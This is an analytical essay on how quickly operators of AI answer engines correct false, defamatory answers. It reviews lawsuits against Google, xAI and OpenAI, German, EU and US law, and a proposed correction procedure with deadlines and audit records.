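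The details changed with the wording of the search. One answer dated the lawsuit to 2022 and another to March 2024. A third implied that Wolf River was among the companies whose settlements had returned more than $300,000 to consumers. A correction that removed only the 2022 lawsuit would have left the other two versions in place. Google's autocomplete also led people to the accusation, as it did in Munich, by suggesting the leading query "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" to anyone who typed the company's name, including ordinary customers.

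PPC Land's timeline lists no notice to Google before Wolf River served its lawsuit on 12 March 2025. By that timeline, 191 days passed between discovery and notice, which don't count towards correction latency. Wolf River may have used a feedback button or written to Google before then, but the timeline doesn't mention either.

Wolf River alleges that three customers cancelled contracts worth about $364,000 in total between 3 and 11 March 2025 because of what they had read. One cancelled a $150,000 order even though the chief executive had explained that the answer was false. Some of the harm would have outlasted any correction, because several customers complained to the attorney general after Overviews had advised people to do so, and a Reddit user repeated the story of the lawsuit in a post that an engine could later retrieve.

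Google said that after learning of the problem, it "acted quickly to fix it". On 11 November 2025, 244 days after Wolf River served the lawsuit, a search for "wolf river electric complaint" still returned the claim that the attorney general was suing the company. Google's statement could still be accurate. It may have fixed the searches that appeared in the lawsuit, most of which contained the word "lawsuit", and missed one that used "complaint" instead. Its block on Overviews about liver tests reportedly also missed differently worded searches at first. An employee may also have checked the answer once, seen no accusation and closed the case.

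A federal court later returned the lawsuit to the Minnesota state courts because Google had missed a deadline, according to Reason's *Large Libel Models*. The ruling did not decide whether Google was liable.

### Ashley MacIsaac

MacIsaac learned of a false Overview in December 2025, when a First Nation north of Halifax, Nova Scotia, confronted him with it and cancelled his concert. Ridder (2026) reports in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* that MacIsaac said the Overview wrongly stated that he was on Canada's sex offender registry and had been convicted of sexual assault and of luring a child over the internet. The First Nation later publicly apologised to him.

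MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario in February 2026 for $1.5 million and ended the lawsuit on 29 July without giving reasons. Ridder could not get an answer from him or from Google, and no court tested his claims. His case is an example of serious harm, but it can't be used to measure how long a correction takes because the report doesn't state when he first notified Google or when the Overview changed.

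### The disputes in days

The table counts days from the first dated notice. For Starbuck's case against Google, the count starts from the letter of 31 July 2025, because his lawsuit concerns outputs produced after that date.

| Dispute | Day 0 | Same claim last recorded | Any disputed claim last recorded | Corrected answer recorded | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich publishers v. Google | 2 February 2026 | Day 8 | Day 8 | Probably by day 80 | Injunction on day 115; Google plans to appeal |
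| Keene v. Google | 27 May 2025 | Day 384 | Day 489 | No date | Amended complaint on day 505 |
| Starbuck v. Google | 31 July 2025 | Unknown | Day 78 | No date | Judge allowed the case to continue on day 358 |
| Wolf River v. Google | 12 March 2025 | Day 244 | Day 244 | No date | Returned to state court |
| MacIsaac v. Google | No date | No date | No date | No date | Withdrawn on 29 July 2026 |
| Starbuck v. Meta | No date | No date | No date | No date | Settled in August 2025 |

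Only the Munich dispute has dates from both before and after the correction. In the others, the last recorded answer gives only a minimum duration, because the claim may have kept appearing after people stopped recording it. The average of 8, 244 and 384 days is 212, which is close to meaningless because it combines a claim that Google corrected with two that may still be appearing.

None of the figures shows what share of answers contained the claim. Someone preparing a lawsuit saves the false answers and has little reason to keep the others. Starbuck's 22 outputs could come from 30 questions or from 3,000. Seventeen of them date from the two weeks to 27 August and five from the next seven weeks. Google may have made some improvement at the end of August, or Starbuck may have asked less often. The list may also mix several products, because Adams uses "Google AI" for all of Google's AI tools,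 and a correction in one might not reach the others.

### Why lawsuits overstate the usual delay

People seldom sue after an operator corrects a false answer, so lawsuits are a biased sample of notices. Suppose an operator receives 1,000 valid notices and corrects 900 of the answers within a week. If three of those 900 people still sue over the harm already done, and ten of the other 100 sue, then 77% of the lawsuits involve an answer that wasn't corrected within a week, compared with only 10% of the notices.

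If a researcher picked six lawsuits against this operator at random, there would be about a 12% chance that all six involved slow corrections. If the operator were much worse and corrected only 100 of the 1,000 answers within a week, the chance would be about 98%. Six slow cases would therefore be some evidence that an operator is usually slow, but a mostly efficient one could produce them too. The number of lawsuits would be more informative, since the worse operator would face about 90 instead of 13, but only if the researcher also knew how many notices each operator had received. Google and Meta don't publish that figure for false claims in AI answers.

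The few known successes, such as OpenAI's filter for the claims about Brian Hood and Google's removal of some liver-test Overviews, mostly became public because journalists were already interested. If Quellmere's owner got an answer corrected through a web form, the press would not cover it. An unknown number of quick corrections may therefore have gone unrecorded. Many failures may have too, because most people would not spend years in court over a wrong answer.

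Settlements also remove some of the strongest cases. Nina Brown, a media law professor at Syracuse University quoted by PPC Land, expects companies to settle when they look vulnerable. Operators usually settle before they have to hand over internal records, which would show when staff read the notice, what they changed and whether anyone checked the result. The lawsuits that continue may therefore be those where the operator has a better defence, such as that the notice was vague or that the user provoked the answers.

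Five of the six disputes are with Google. A company with so many users would attract more lawsuits than a smaller one even if it corrected its answers faster, so these cases can't show whether Google is slower than OpenAI, Perplexity or xAI.

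## What does the law require of an operator, and how soon?

None of the laws that subjects have used against operators so far specifies how many days an operator has to correct a false answer. German courts can order an operator to stop making a claim, and EU data protection law gives individuals a right to accurate data. US law mainly offers compensation, which usually depends on what the operator knew.

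### Why the Munich court held Google responsible

Under German law, a company can demand an end to false statements that damage its business reputation, even if nobody was at fault. The Munich publishers' case therefore depended mainly on whose statement the AI Overview was. A company that makes a false statement is directly responsible for it, while a search engine that only lists other people's pages has to act once it receives specific notice of an obvious violation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied that rule to search engines in 2018, reasoning that people can't use the web without them and that no search company can reasonably check every page in advance.

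Google argued that the same rule covered AI Overviews. It said that the Overview automatically displayed other people's information, that links showed where the information came from, and that readers know not to trust AI blindly. On this view, Google had no duty to act because the publishers' letter did not reveal an obvious violation.

LG München I disagreed. The Overview answered the search with "Yes", described the supposed scam under its own headings and advised readers what to do. It also connected the publishers with dubious companies, which none of the linked pages did. The court concluded that the Overview was Google's own statement, because Google had introduced the AI and nobody else could influence its algorithms. Google could also check such a statement by comparing it with its source pages, without contacting any website. And people can use the web without AI Overviews, so the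 main reason for sparing search engines did not apply.

The links did not free Google from responsibility either. German courts have long held newspapers responsible for a front page that makes complete sense by itself, even if the article inside gives a different account, because many people read only the front page. The court applied the same reasoning to Overviews. It added that Overviews would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for them if readers had to check every link.

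The court also saw a gap in protection, because the publishers couldn't sue the linked websites, which had never made the accusation. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would be responsible for a false Overview that took some research to disprove. This argument is strongest when an Overview merges information or invents it, because the subject of a false article that is accurately summarised can still sue the newspaper. Even so, the court held Google responsible for some accusations that might have come from customer reviews, because the Overview had turned them into statements of its own.

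Google therefore could not use the protection that the EU's Digital Services Act gives companies that store other people's content, or the more lenient rule for search engines. The EU's AI Act did not help the publishers, because all it adds to any other remedies they have is the right to complain to a regulator.

Google had the burden of proving the factual claims that seriously damaged the publishers' reputation, and reviews by unknown customers were not enough. The publishers had to disprove the claim that they worked with a debt collector, because it was not damaging in the same way, and they did not do so. Quellmere's owner would be in a strong position over a fraud accusation, but might have to prove that a harmless-looking error was false.

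The court accepted that Google could in principle rely on freedom of expression, but gave it little weight because an algorithm had produced the opinions and they rested on untrue facts. ASIS International overstates the ruling when it reports that the court denied AI statements any free speech protection.

The court also considered that an operator's duty to check a particular statement might begin only when somebody objects to it, but it did not have to decide this because the publishers had already objected. The judgment is therefore good authority against an operator that ignores a notice, but somewhat weaker authority against one that never received any.

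### An order that continues after the text disappears

Google argued that the dispute was over because the old text no longer appeared. The court accepted that the text was gone for the time being, but held in paragraph 83 of the judgment that the risk of repetition remained. Google could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the same statements again. It had also not signed the binding promise to stop, with a penalty for breaking it, that normally settles such cases in Germany.

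By this reasoning, even thousands of clean test answers wouldn't have been enough, because the court wanted a commitment about the future.

For each breach, Google faces a fine of up to €250,000. If the court can't collect the fine, it can have Google's managers detained instead. German courts impose such fines only if the company was at fault. Google might pay nothing if the accusation returned once despite careful precautions. It would be harder to excuse a return caused by releasing a new model without testing for the banned claim.

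Google had also objected that the order did not specify the search terms. The court replied that this was unnecessary, because the attached Overviews showed clearly enough which statements it was banning. So blocking the query "Verlagshaus24 Betrugsmasche" would not be a safe way to comply, since another query could bring up the same statement. The court also refused to limit the ban to Germany.

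Google has said that it will appeal and that the decision is not yet final, but the order is enforceable in the meantime. An appeal would go to the higher regional court in Munich and end there, because the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, does not review interim injunctions. The Federal Court could rule on AI Overviews only if someone brought a full lawsuit, which would take much longer.

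### Campact and Grok's public post

Another German court had reached a similar result eight months earlier. On 6 August 2025 Grok replied to a user on X with a list of organisations it described as heavily dependent on state funding. The list included Campact, a German campaigning association, and Grok stated that a high share of Campact's money came from the federal government. Campact denies receiving any state money, directly or indirectly. According to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI*, the association found out about the claim because the exchange was public.

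The Hamburg regional court (LG Hamburg, 2025) granted an interim injunction against xAI on 23 September, 48 days after the post. It did so without a hearing, partly because the post was still online. xAI had a chance to respond but submitted nothing to show that the claim was true.

The court held that it made no difference that an AI had written the post. Readers would give Grok's statements particular weight because Grok described them as based on facts. xAI ran the account and had adopted the statements as its own by presenting them there. The maximum fine is again €250,000 per breach. The order quotes Grok's whole list but bans only the underlined words, so Grok's statements about the other organisations can stay.

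This case was easier than most because everyone could see the same post. Campact didn't have to prove that an answer had appeared, and xAI could find the post and delete it. The court gave less than a page of reasons for its order and did not discuss whether xAI's responsibility depended on a notice. According to the published copy, it is unknown whether the order is final.

The court also took into account that Campact had pursued the case quickly enough. A subject who spends months waiting for an operator's reply may lose access to this fast procedure.

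### What data protection law adds

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects only individuals, so the Munich publishers could not use it. The same limit would divide Quellmere's complaints. The firm couldn't invoke the GDPR over the invented £80,000 fine, but its director could do so over the fraud accusation. (Quellmere is in England, where the law kept very similar rules after Brexit.)

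The GDPR requires a company to keep the personal data it uses accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Individuals can also demand a correction or, in some circumstances, erasure. The right to erasure has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression. While the company checks a disputed fact, the person can ask it to restrict its use of the data. For an answer engine, that could mean temporarily filtering out the disputed claim.

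The company has one month from the request to report what it has done. If the request is complex, or the company has received many, it can take two more months, but it must explain the delay within the first month. If it refuses, it must give its reasons within a month and mention the right to complain to a regulator.

Suppose Quellmere's director sends a request on 22 March. The reply is due by 22 April, or by 22 June with the full extension. At 60 false answers a day, 1,860 would appear by the first date and 5,520 by the second. The operator could not defend all of them by saying the deadline had not passed, because the duty to correct the data "without undue delay" applies throughout. But that phrase sets no specific time limit, so the director would have to argue about what delay was reasonable.

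The digital rights group noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI under these rules. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said that it could not correct the date and could block it only by also filtering out other information about the person. Although the error is minor, the complaint is a good test of whether an operator that can only block a false claim meets a legal duty to correct it. No decision on that complaint appears to be public.

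The other complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man who ChatGPT falsely said had killed two of his sons. noyb (2025) told Norway's data protection authority that the invented story contained real details, including his home town, the number of his sons and roughly the age difference between them. Those details would make the story more believable to anyone who knew him. Holmen had complained to OpenAI and received a standard reply that did not address his case.

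noyb wants the authority to make OpenAI delete the false output and fine-tune its model so that it gives accurate results about Holmen. It also asked for a temporary limit on the use of his data during the investigation, and suggested a fine. As noyb acknowledged, ChatGPT had gained web search since the false answer and was probably less likely to repeat it, but the original conversation still existed. A regulator would have to decide whether hiding the claim behind a search result or a filter is enough, or whether the model itself must change. An order to fine-tune the model would be much slower to carry out than a filter, and post-training can leave a claim in the weights anyway.

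The GDPR's one-month limit applies to the operator but not to the regulator, so enforcement can take much longer. noyb argued that Norway should handle its complaint because OpenAI's Dublin office had no real power over the model, but noyb's case page lists Ireland's Data Protection Commission as the lead authority by 30 June 2025, 102 days after the complaint. About ten months after filing, the case was still pending.

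### What a US plaintiff has to prove

In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation has to prove "actual malice", a standard the Supreme Court set in *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964. It means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and it has nothing to do with spite. The plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence that this was true of the people responsible for the statement, not just of the company in general.

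A private individual or a small firm like Quellmere usually has to prove only negligence, or a lack of reasonable care, to recover compensation for actual harm. But anyone with a public role in the matter may have to meet the higher standard.

Actual malice is hard to apply to an answer engine because usually no employee reads an answer before it appears. Employees may know that the model makes mistakes without knowing about a particular one. Once an employee has read a notice that Quellmere's director was never the convicted man, with the company records attached, the operator can no longer argue that nobody there knew. The notice doesn't by itself prove actual malice, since an employee may honestly disbelieve it, or may try to fix the answer and fail.

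*Walters v. OpenAI* is an example of a case without such evidence. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, the radio host Mark Walters sued in June 2023 after a journalist, Fred Riehl, received a ChatGPT response stating that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzling from a gun-rights foundation. Walters was not a party to that lawsuit. The Georgia court initially let his case continue, then gave judgment for OpenAI in May 2025, after the two sides exchanged evidence.

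The reasons are described by the Delaware judge in Starbuck's case, Adams.

  

A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, and Riehl himself did not believe it. OpenAI had also warned users. Walters argued that OpenAI was reckless because it marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing it could invent things, but he had no evidence that anyone at the company could have known this particular answer would probably be false.

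Starbuck's case differs on that last point, because he says he warned Google's legal department before all 22 of the answers in his lawsuit. Google objected that he had not disclosed what the letters said and that they had gone to lawyers, not to the engineers responsible for the AI. Adams held that neither objection could end the case at this stage. It was possible that the letters identified the same 22 statements and reached the people in charge of the answers, and that those people could have acted but did not. Starbuck will need evidence for each of these claims.

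A subject can make that proof easier by quoting the false answer in the first notice, explaining why it is false and asking the operator to confirm who has received the notice. If the notice reads only "Your AI is lying about me", the operator can say that it didn't know which claim to fix.

Starbuck also relies on an alleged admission, generated by Google's AI, of a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams called the theory sensational but did not dismiss it before seeing any evidence. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) also singles out this theory of actual malice. The AI's answer is a much weaker basis for actual malice than the letters, because a language model has no reliable access to its developers' intentions and Starbuck himself alleges that the same AI generates false statements about him.

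Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) reported in September that Keene's lawsuit could go forward. Bot Mutiny adds that the court treated Keene as a limited public figure, a public figure only on certain subjects, so he too has to prove actual malice. His amended complaint relies on his repeated notices and Google's alleged private apology. If Google did apologise, that would be stronger evidence than a letter, because it would show that someone at the company had accepted the error.

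| | Walters v. OpenAI | Starbuck v. Google | Keene v. Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage of the ruling | After both sides had exchanged evidence | Before evidence | Before evidence |
| Earlier warning to the operator | No evidence of one | Alleged | Alleged for some answers |
| Disclaimer | OpenAI proved that users saw it | Left for later | Disputed |
| Result | Judgment for OpenAI | Case continues | Part of the case continues |

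The rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because Walters lost on the evidence, while Starbuck and Keene have only had to make allegations. Starbuck faced an especially low standard, since Delaware courts ask whether success is conceivable. Federal courts, where Keene is suing, require a claim to be plausible, so his ruling is slightly more encouraging for other plaintiffs. Either man could still lose for the same reasons as Walters.

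### Do disclaimers protect the operator?

Google argued in Keene's case that ordinary users would not believe that AI Overviews convey facts, because disclaimers accompany them, and described Overviews as starting points for research (brief reported in Mealey's, *Google*, 2026). The court found that it could not decide the point yet because the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared at all. Adams likewise wanted to know what the warning said, how prominent it was and whether the people who read about Starbuck saw it.

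Responding to the Munich judgment, however, Google said that the "overwhelming majority" of Overviews provide accurate information. If that is true, readers have good reason to believe them, which makes it harder to argue that nobody would believe a false one.

A disclaimer is most convincing when the reader has other grounds for doubt, as Riehl did, and less so when a customer about to choose a window firm sees "Yes" at the top of a search page. It also seems weaker once the operator has been notified of a false answer. "AI may make mistakes" is a fair warning from a company that doesn't know which answers are wrong, but an operator that has been told about the Quellmere answer knows more than it discloses in that warning. In Europe, noyb goes further and treats OpenAI's warnings as an admission that its model cannot meet the GDPR's accuracy requirement.

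### Section 230 and court orders against speech

Section 230, a US law from 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. This is why people usually can't sue a social network over another user's post. The protection does not cover information the service helped create or develop, and whether a generated answer counts as such information remains unsettled.

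Whether Section 230 protects the operator could depend on where the error came from. If an engine invents the £80,000 fine or merges the two Quellmere firms, nobody else provided the claim, and the operator has little basis for this defence. If the engine closely follows a newspaper's false insolvency report, the operator can argue that the newspaper provided the information. The subject would reply that the engine chose the page and wrote the sentence. The operator's case would be strongest if the answer quoted the article word for word.

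Section 230 can protect a service even after it receives a notice, as a federal appeals court held in *Zeran v. America Online* in 1997. If the law covered Quellmere's insolvency answer, the operator could read the owner's notice, leave the answer unchanged and owe nothing for defamation. Adams's ruling does not resolve whether the law covers such answers, because Google based its motion on damages, actual malice and whether anyone else had received the statements. Google also assumed, for that motion only, that an AI's output can be defamatory.

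The First Amendment also makes it very difficult to get a US court order against a statement before a court has finally decided that the statement is false and defamatory. Some states allow a narrow ban after that decision. California's Supreme Court, for example, held in 2007 that a court could forbid a person from repeating statements found defamatory at trial. It is also unclear whether the same limits protect a model's output.

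An American subject therefore has no good equivalent of the interim orders in Munich and Hamburg. Starbuck waited 275 days after filing his lawsuit to learn that it could continue, and Walters lost his after almost two years. The prospect of damages may persuade an operator to correct an answer sooner, but a judge is unlikely to order a correction within weeks.

### Liability from the first answer or only after notice?

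The best argument for liability from the first answer is that the subject often can't see the harm happening. In the Quellmere example, the fraud accusation appeared in 60 answers a day for 21 days before the notice and 11 days after it, which makes 1,260 false answers before and 660 after. A rule that imposes liability only after notice would ignore about two-thirds of them. It would also give the operator little reason to prevent errors that nobody has reported, even though the operator designed the system, profits from it and can compare an answer with its sources.

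The best argument for waiting until an operator receives a notice is that it can't know the truth about every window firm in England. Checking an answer against its sources doesn't help if the sources are wrong, and it flags many answers that may be right, since a claim can be true even if the cited pages don't support it. An operator that risked a lawsuit over each flagged answer might stop answering critical questions about anybody, including people who have committed fraud. A notice points the operator to an answer that someone has reason to dispute.

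Under a notice rule, an operator may delete an accurate statement because that is easier than investigating a dishonest complaint. The Munich court's approach to proof doesn't remove this risk. The court accepted a sworn statement as sufficient because Google offered nothing substantial against it, and a busy operator may often have nothing to offer.

Considering the remedies separately resolves much of the disagreement. An order to stop repeating a false claim is a small burden on an honest operator, and German law grants one even when the operator is not at fault. Compensation for the 1,260 earlier answers is a bigger burden, and it is fairer to require it only if the operator was careless. Liability from the first answer seems most justified when an engine accuses a named person of a crime that none of its sources links to that person. The operator can detect the missing link before showing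 the answer, without knowing whether the accusation is true. When an engine accurately summarizes a false newspaper article, it is more reasonable for liability to start once the operator has been notified.

### Deadlines to reply, to act and to prevent repetition

An operator can meet one legal duty and still fail another. Google, for instance, replied to the Munich publishers the same day, but its reply did not correct the Overview. A filter can block an accusation within hours, but the accusation may return when the operator switches to a new model.

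| Law | Reply | Act | Prevent repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| German injunction law | No general deadline; the subject's letter usually sets one | Once the court order takes effect | For as long as the order stands, with fines for breaches |
| GDPR, individuals only | One month, or three with an extension | Without undue delay | A continuing duty to keep data accurate |
| US defamation law | No general deadline | No fixed deadline, but inaction after a notice can be evidence of actual malice | Usually no order before a final judgment |

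If Quellmere's owner sent a notice on 22 March and a German court took as long as the one in Munich, the order would arrive on 15 July. At 60 a day, 6,900 false answers would have appeared by then. The order would still be useful because it would also apply to the models the operator released in August and September.

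## What correction times and records could operators commit to?

An operator could publish its own deadlines for correcting false answers without waiting for a law or a court to set them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all let people report a false answer, but none promises on its reporting pages to correct it by a particular time.

### What a complainant can do now

Quellmere's director could ask OpenAI to keep the fraud accusation out of ChatGPT's answers through an online form, with or without a ChatGPT account. According to OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, the request has to include links to the chats, detailed reasons and proof of identity. The links may be hard to get, because the customer who saw the accusation has to share the chat first. OpenAI weighs accuracy along with factors such as the person's public role and the public interest. It "cannot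 independently investigate disputed facts", so a court document or company record is more useful than a long denial.

The form covers personal data, so Quellmere Windows probably couldn't use it for the invented £80,000 fine. OpenAI's *Privacy and policies* lists a separate channel for reporting content that may break the law, which the company could try.

Google has several channels for reporting errors. Users can click the thumbs-down button under an AI Overview and fill out a form, which sends Google their comment along with the search and its results. This preserves the evidence well, but Google treats it as feedback and doesn't promise a reply. Under Google's *Report Content for Legal Reasons*, a legal complaint should include the exact web address of the content, with a separate notice for each product, and the sender gets a reference number. A web address is a poor way to identify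 an Overview, since the same search can produce different text minutes later. In the Gemini app, users can select "Report legal issue" below an answer. Google acknowledges in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) that some privacy laws let people request corrections to inaccurate personal data in Gemini's answers.

Anthropic asks for details such as the prompt, screenshots and any web addresses in Claude's answer. It promises "a reasonable effort" to correct false personal data but warns that this may not always be possible, according to its privacy policy as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms.

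| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | Privacy form | Feedback button, legal form or Gemini menu | Privacy request |
| Evidence | Chat links, reasons, proof of identity | Web address and explanation (legal form) | Prompt, screenshots or other details |
| Promised time | None | "As soon as we can" | None |
| After a refusal | Complaint to a data protection authority | Appeal to Google | Complaint to a data protection authority |

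Where the GDPR applies, all three companies still have to answer an individual's request within one month. Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Perplexity may offer more or less than these three.

According to OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026), the company received 76,626 correction requests worldwide in 2024, granted 98.6% of them at least in part and responded in less than 72 hours on average. But the figures don't separate false answers from errors in users' own account details, which are much easier to correct. The average also covers only the time to respond, not the time to make a correction.

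### A procedure with separate deadlines

An operator could commit to a separate time limit for each step of a correction. A single deadline would be either too long for a filter or too short for a lasting repair.

| Step | Latest time after the notice | Software or person |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm receipt and preserve the logs | 1 hour | Software |
| Reproduce the answer | 24 hours | Software, with a person checking unclear matches |
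| Identify the likely origin | 48 hours | Software traces the passages and a person reviews the result |
| Decide whether to suppress the claim provisionally | 48 hours | Person |
| Make a lasting fix | 21 days | Engineers |
| Test the fix | 24 days | Software, with people checking a sample |
| Send the complainant a dated record | 28 days | Software drafts it and a person approves it |
| Retest | Before every model release | Software, with a person reviewing failures |

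The notice should contain the false statement, the prompt, the date, the product and the reason the statement is false. A button beside the answer could fill in most of this automatically. The operator has to preserve the logs at once because some are soon deleted. Google, for example, keeps temporary Gemini chats for 72 hours, so an employee who opened the notice a week later might find nothing to examine.

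The operator then uses software to repeat the question in many wordings. If the claim doesn't reappear, the operator shouldn't close the case, because even a long run of answers without the claim can't rule out that it still appears occasionally. The saved answer is enough to show that the claim appeared.

Software looks for the origin of the false claim by comparing it with the passages the engine retrieved. A reviewer has to check the comparison, particularly for names, since the software may make the same mistake as the engine. Operators can provisionally suppress the claim before this work is finished if the accusation is serious and plainly unsupported.

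Three weeks should be enough for an operator to exclude a page or separate two firms that its own systems have confused, since Google takes only a day or two to act on a website owner's instruction to keep content out of its AI features. Correcting a claim in the model's weights may have to wait months for a new model. In that case, the operator would keep its filter or correction note in place and describe the claim as suppressed, because calling it corrected would be misleading.

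The final record should be short enough for Quellmere's owner to show to a customer. It could say, "We received your notice on 22 March and suppressed the claim on 24 March. Our system had confused two companies. We repaired this on 8 April and found no false statement in 300 varied answers between 9 and 11 April." It should also list the products tested, the highest recurrence rate still plausible after the tests, and how to appeal. Sending it by day 28 meets the GDPR's one-month deadline.

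### Three complaints about the Quellmere firms

In the mistaken identity case, the director of Quellmere Windows reports the fraud accusation on 22 March and attaches both firms' company records. The court report the engine cited names the director of Quellmere Glazing in Cork, which contradicts the engine's answer, so a reviewer can approve suppressing the answer in minutes.

Suppose the operator still takes the full 48 hours and its filter leaves a recurrence rate of 2%. At 200 queries a day, 120 false answers appear before the filter takes effect, and 76 more appear before the lasting fix on 12 April. The total is 196, compared with 660 in the earlier example, where the correction took 11 days. The procedure works well here because nobody has to decide between two people's accounts.

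A customer tells a local newspaper that Quellmere Windows kept a £4,000 deposit and never fitted the windows. Quellmere replies that it had already made the windows when the customer cancelled. The newspaper prints both accounts, and an answer engine summarises the article as "Quellmere takes deposits and disappears".

The operator can't establish who is right, but it can see that the article describes one disputed order while the answer describes a habit. It should suppress the general accusation within 48 hours. As a lasting fix, the answer should attribute the complaint to the customer and include Quellmere's reply. If the owner wants the dispute left out entirely, the operator should refuse, and the owner can take it up with the newspaper or a court. Attribution may not fully protect the operator, because in many legal systems a person can be liable for repeating someone else's accusation.

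Sometimes the disputed report is true. The convicted director in Cork sends a notice denying the conviction and attaches the company record of Quellmere Windows as proof, but the court report and the company number both match Quellmere Glazing. The reviewer should reject the notice within 48 hours, leave the answer in place and explain how to appeal. A rule that suppressed every disputed claim until day 21 would hide an accurate answer about a fraudster from people deciding whether to pay a deposit.

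If the director argues instead that the conviction is too old to matter, the operator has to balance privacy against the public interest. OpenAI's form accepts requests about both inaccurate and outdated information. An operator should count the two kinds of request separately, because hiding a true but old conviction isn't a correction, and counting it as one would distort the operator's latency figures.

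### False notices and the burden of proof

People already abuse removal systems. Techdirt (2021) describes companies that obtained court orders by fraud to remove unwelcome search results, and others that forged the orders. Google accepts only valid orders signed by a judge, according to its *Circumvention, counterfeit, and court orders*. A forger can copy a signature, so an operator should also confirm the case number with the court.

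It would be fair to require from each side only what it can realistically supply. The subject identifies the claim, explains why it is false and provides any records that exist. The operator then has to produce a source that supports the claim. Quellmere can't prove that no regulator ever fined it, but the operator can search its logs for a page that reports the fine. If there is no such page, the operator should suppress the claim. If there is a credible one, the subject needs stronger evidence than a denial. A regulator's letter confirming that there was no fine would usually be enough.

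This rule still lets some dishonest notices through. Suppose an operator receives 1,000 notices a day, 100 of them dishonest, and catches 80 of those at first review. The other 20 each suppress a true statement every day. If the operator catches those in a full review on day 21, about 420 true statements are missing from answers at any time. Without the full review, 7,300 are missing after a year. The second review therefore matters more than slightly improving the first.

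If the operator misses the day-21 deadline, the outcome should depend on the evidence. The suppression could lapse if a credible source supports the claim and continue if none does. If every suppression lapsed at the deadline, an operator could restore an invented accusation by failing to review it.

Hidden statements are also hard to challenge because a sentence in a generated answer has no author outside the operator who could complain, as the author of a removed social network post can. The operator could tell the publisher of a source page that it has stopped using a particular statement and let the publisher object. It could also stop applying the 48-hour limit to anyone who has knowingly sent false notices, but still accept their later complaints and handle them more slowly.

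The operator has to make the first decision because only it can act within 48 hours. An outside body should hear appeals. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), online platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally. In the first half of 2025, independent settlement bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. People are more likely to appeal bad decisions, so neither figure is an overall error rate, but a second review often changed the result.

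### Deadlines in older removal systems

Google already handles defamation complaints about Google Maps quickly. In the first half of 2025, it received 930,825 such notices in the EU, according to its *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025). The median time to act on a Maps notice was less than a day. By contrast, the Munich publishers waited 22 days before Google asked them for more information about an AI Overview.

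The report has no matching notice figures for Google Search. Maps is also an easier case, because Google can delete a customer's review once, whereas an Overview can repeat a claim in new words. Speed may also reduce accuracy. Software handled 66% of the Maps notices without human involvement. Across all automated moderation on Maps, including decisions unrelated to notices, 88% of decisions were correct. If that rate also held for the notices that software handled, about 74,000 of those decisions would have been wrong.

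A formal order doesn't necessarily bring a faster response than an ordinary notice. YouTube took a median of 17 days to act on the 36 removal orders it received from EU authorities, compared with less than a day for notices. The orders may have involved harder questions, and a median based on so few orders is weak evidence.

European search delisting, often called the right to be forgotten, resembles correction because a person asks a search company to stop showing harmful information. Google removes the page only from searches for the person's name and frequently refuses requests that have no clear legal basis. The GDPR's time limits for replies apply to these requests too.

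Delisting leaves the page online and available through other searches, which may be a reasonable compromise for a true but outdated report. It would be a poor remedy for the accusation against Quellmere's director, because an answer engine could still repeat it when asked "Which window firms have fraud convictions?" A delisted page also has a fixed address that software can recognise, unlike a claim in a generated answer. Google typically limits removals under a local law to the country concerned, but a claim based on mistaken identity needs correcting in every country.

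The US Take It Down Act has a much shorter deadline. It covers intimate images shared without consent, including AI-generated ones. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces these rules, says a platform has 48 hours after a valid request to remove the image and known identical copies. Each violation can carry a penalty of $53,088. People who have waited longer can complain to the commission, according to its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). Platforms had a year to prepare before the requirement took effect on 19 May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025).

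The FTC also recommends giving each request a tracking number and sending a message that explains the outcome. Both would work well for complaints about false answers. The 48-hour limit is harder to apply to them, because a platform can find copies of an image by their digital fingerprint, but rewording an accusation changes its fingerprint. Image requests also concern consent, and the person in the image is the best witness to that, whereas people who complain about an accusation may be the least reliable witnesses to whether it's true.

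The Act offers little protection against false requests. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, notes that platforms don't have to verify a claim or the sender's identity, and that knowingly false notices carry no penalty under the Act. The Act also has no process for restoring removed material. The Regulatory Review's *The Promise and Limits of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) predicts excessive removal, because a platform risks enforcement if it is slow but has immunity if it removes too much in good faith. If answer engines faced the same incentive, their operators would hide true statements about convictions and fines.

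An audit of platform removals described by the University of Michigan School of Information suggests that platforms act on reports backed by legal pressure. One of its researchers criticises the Act for making victims find and report the material each time it reappears. For answer engines, the retest before each model release would make the operator, rather than the person affected, check whether a false claim has returned.

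### How outsiders could check the promise

A published deadline is of little use unless outsiders can check whether the operator met it. For every notice of a false claim, the operator should keep the answer, the date, the model version, the search queries, the retrieved passages and a list of later changes. Without these records, even an honest operator might not know whether a claim disappeared because of a repair or an ordinary change in the search results.

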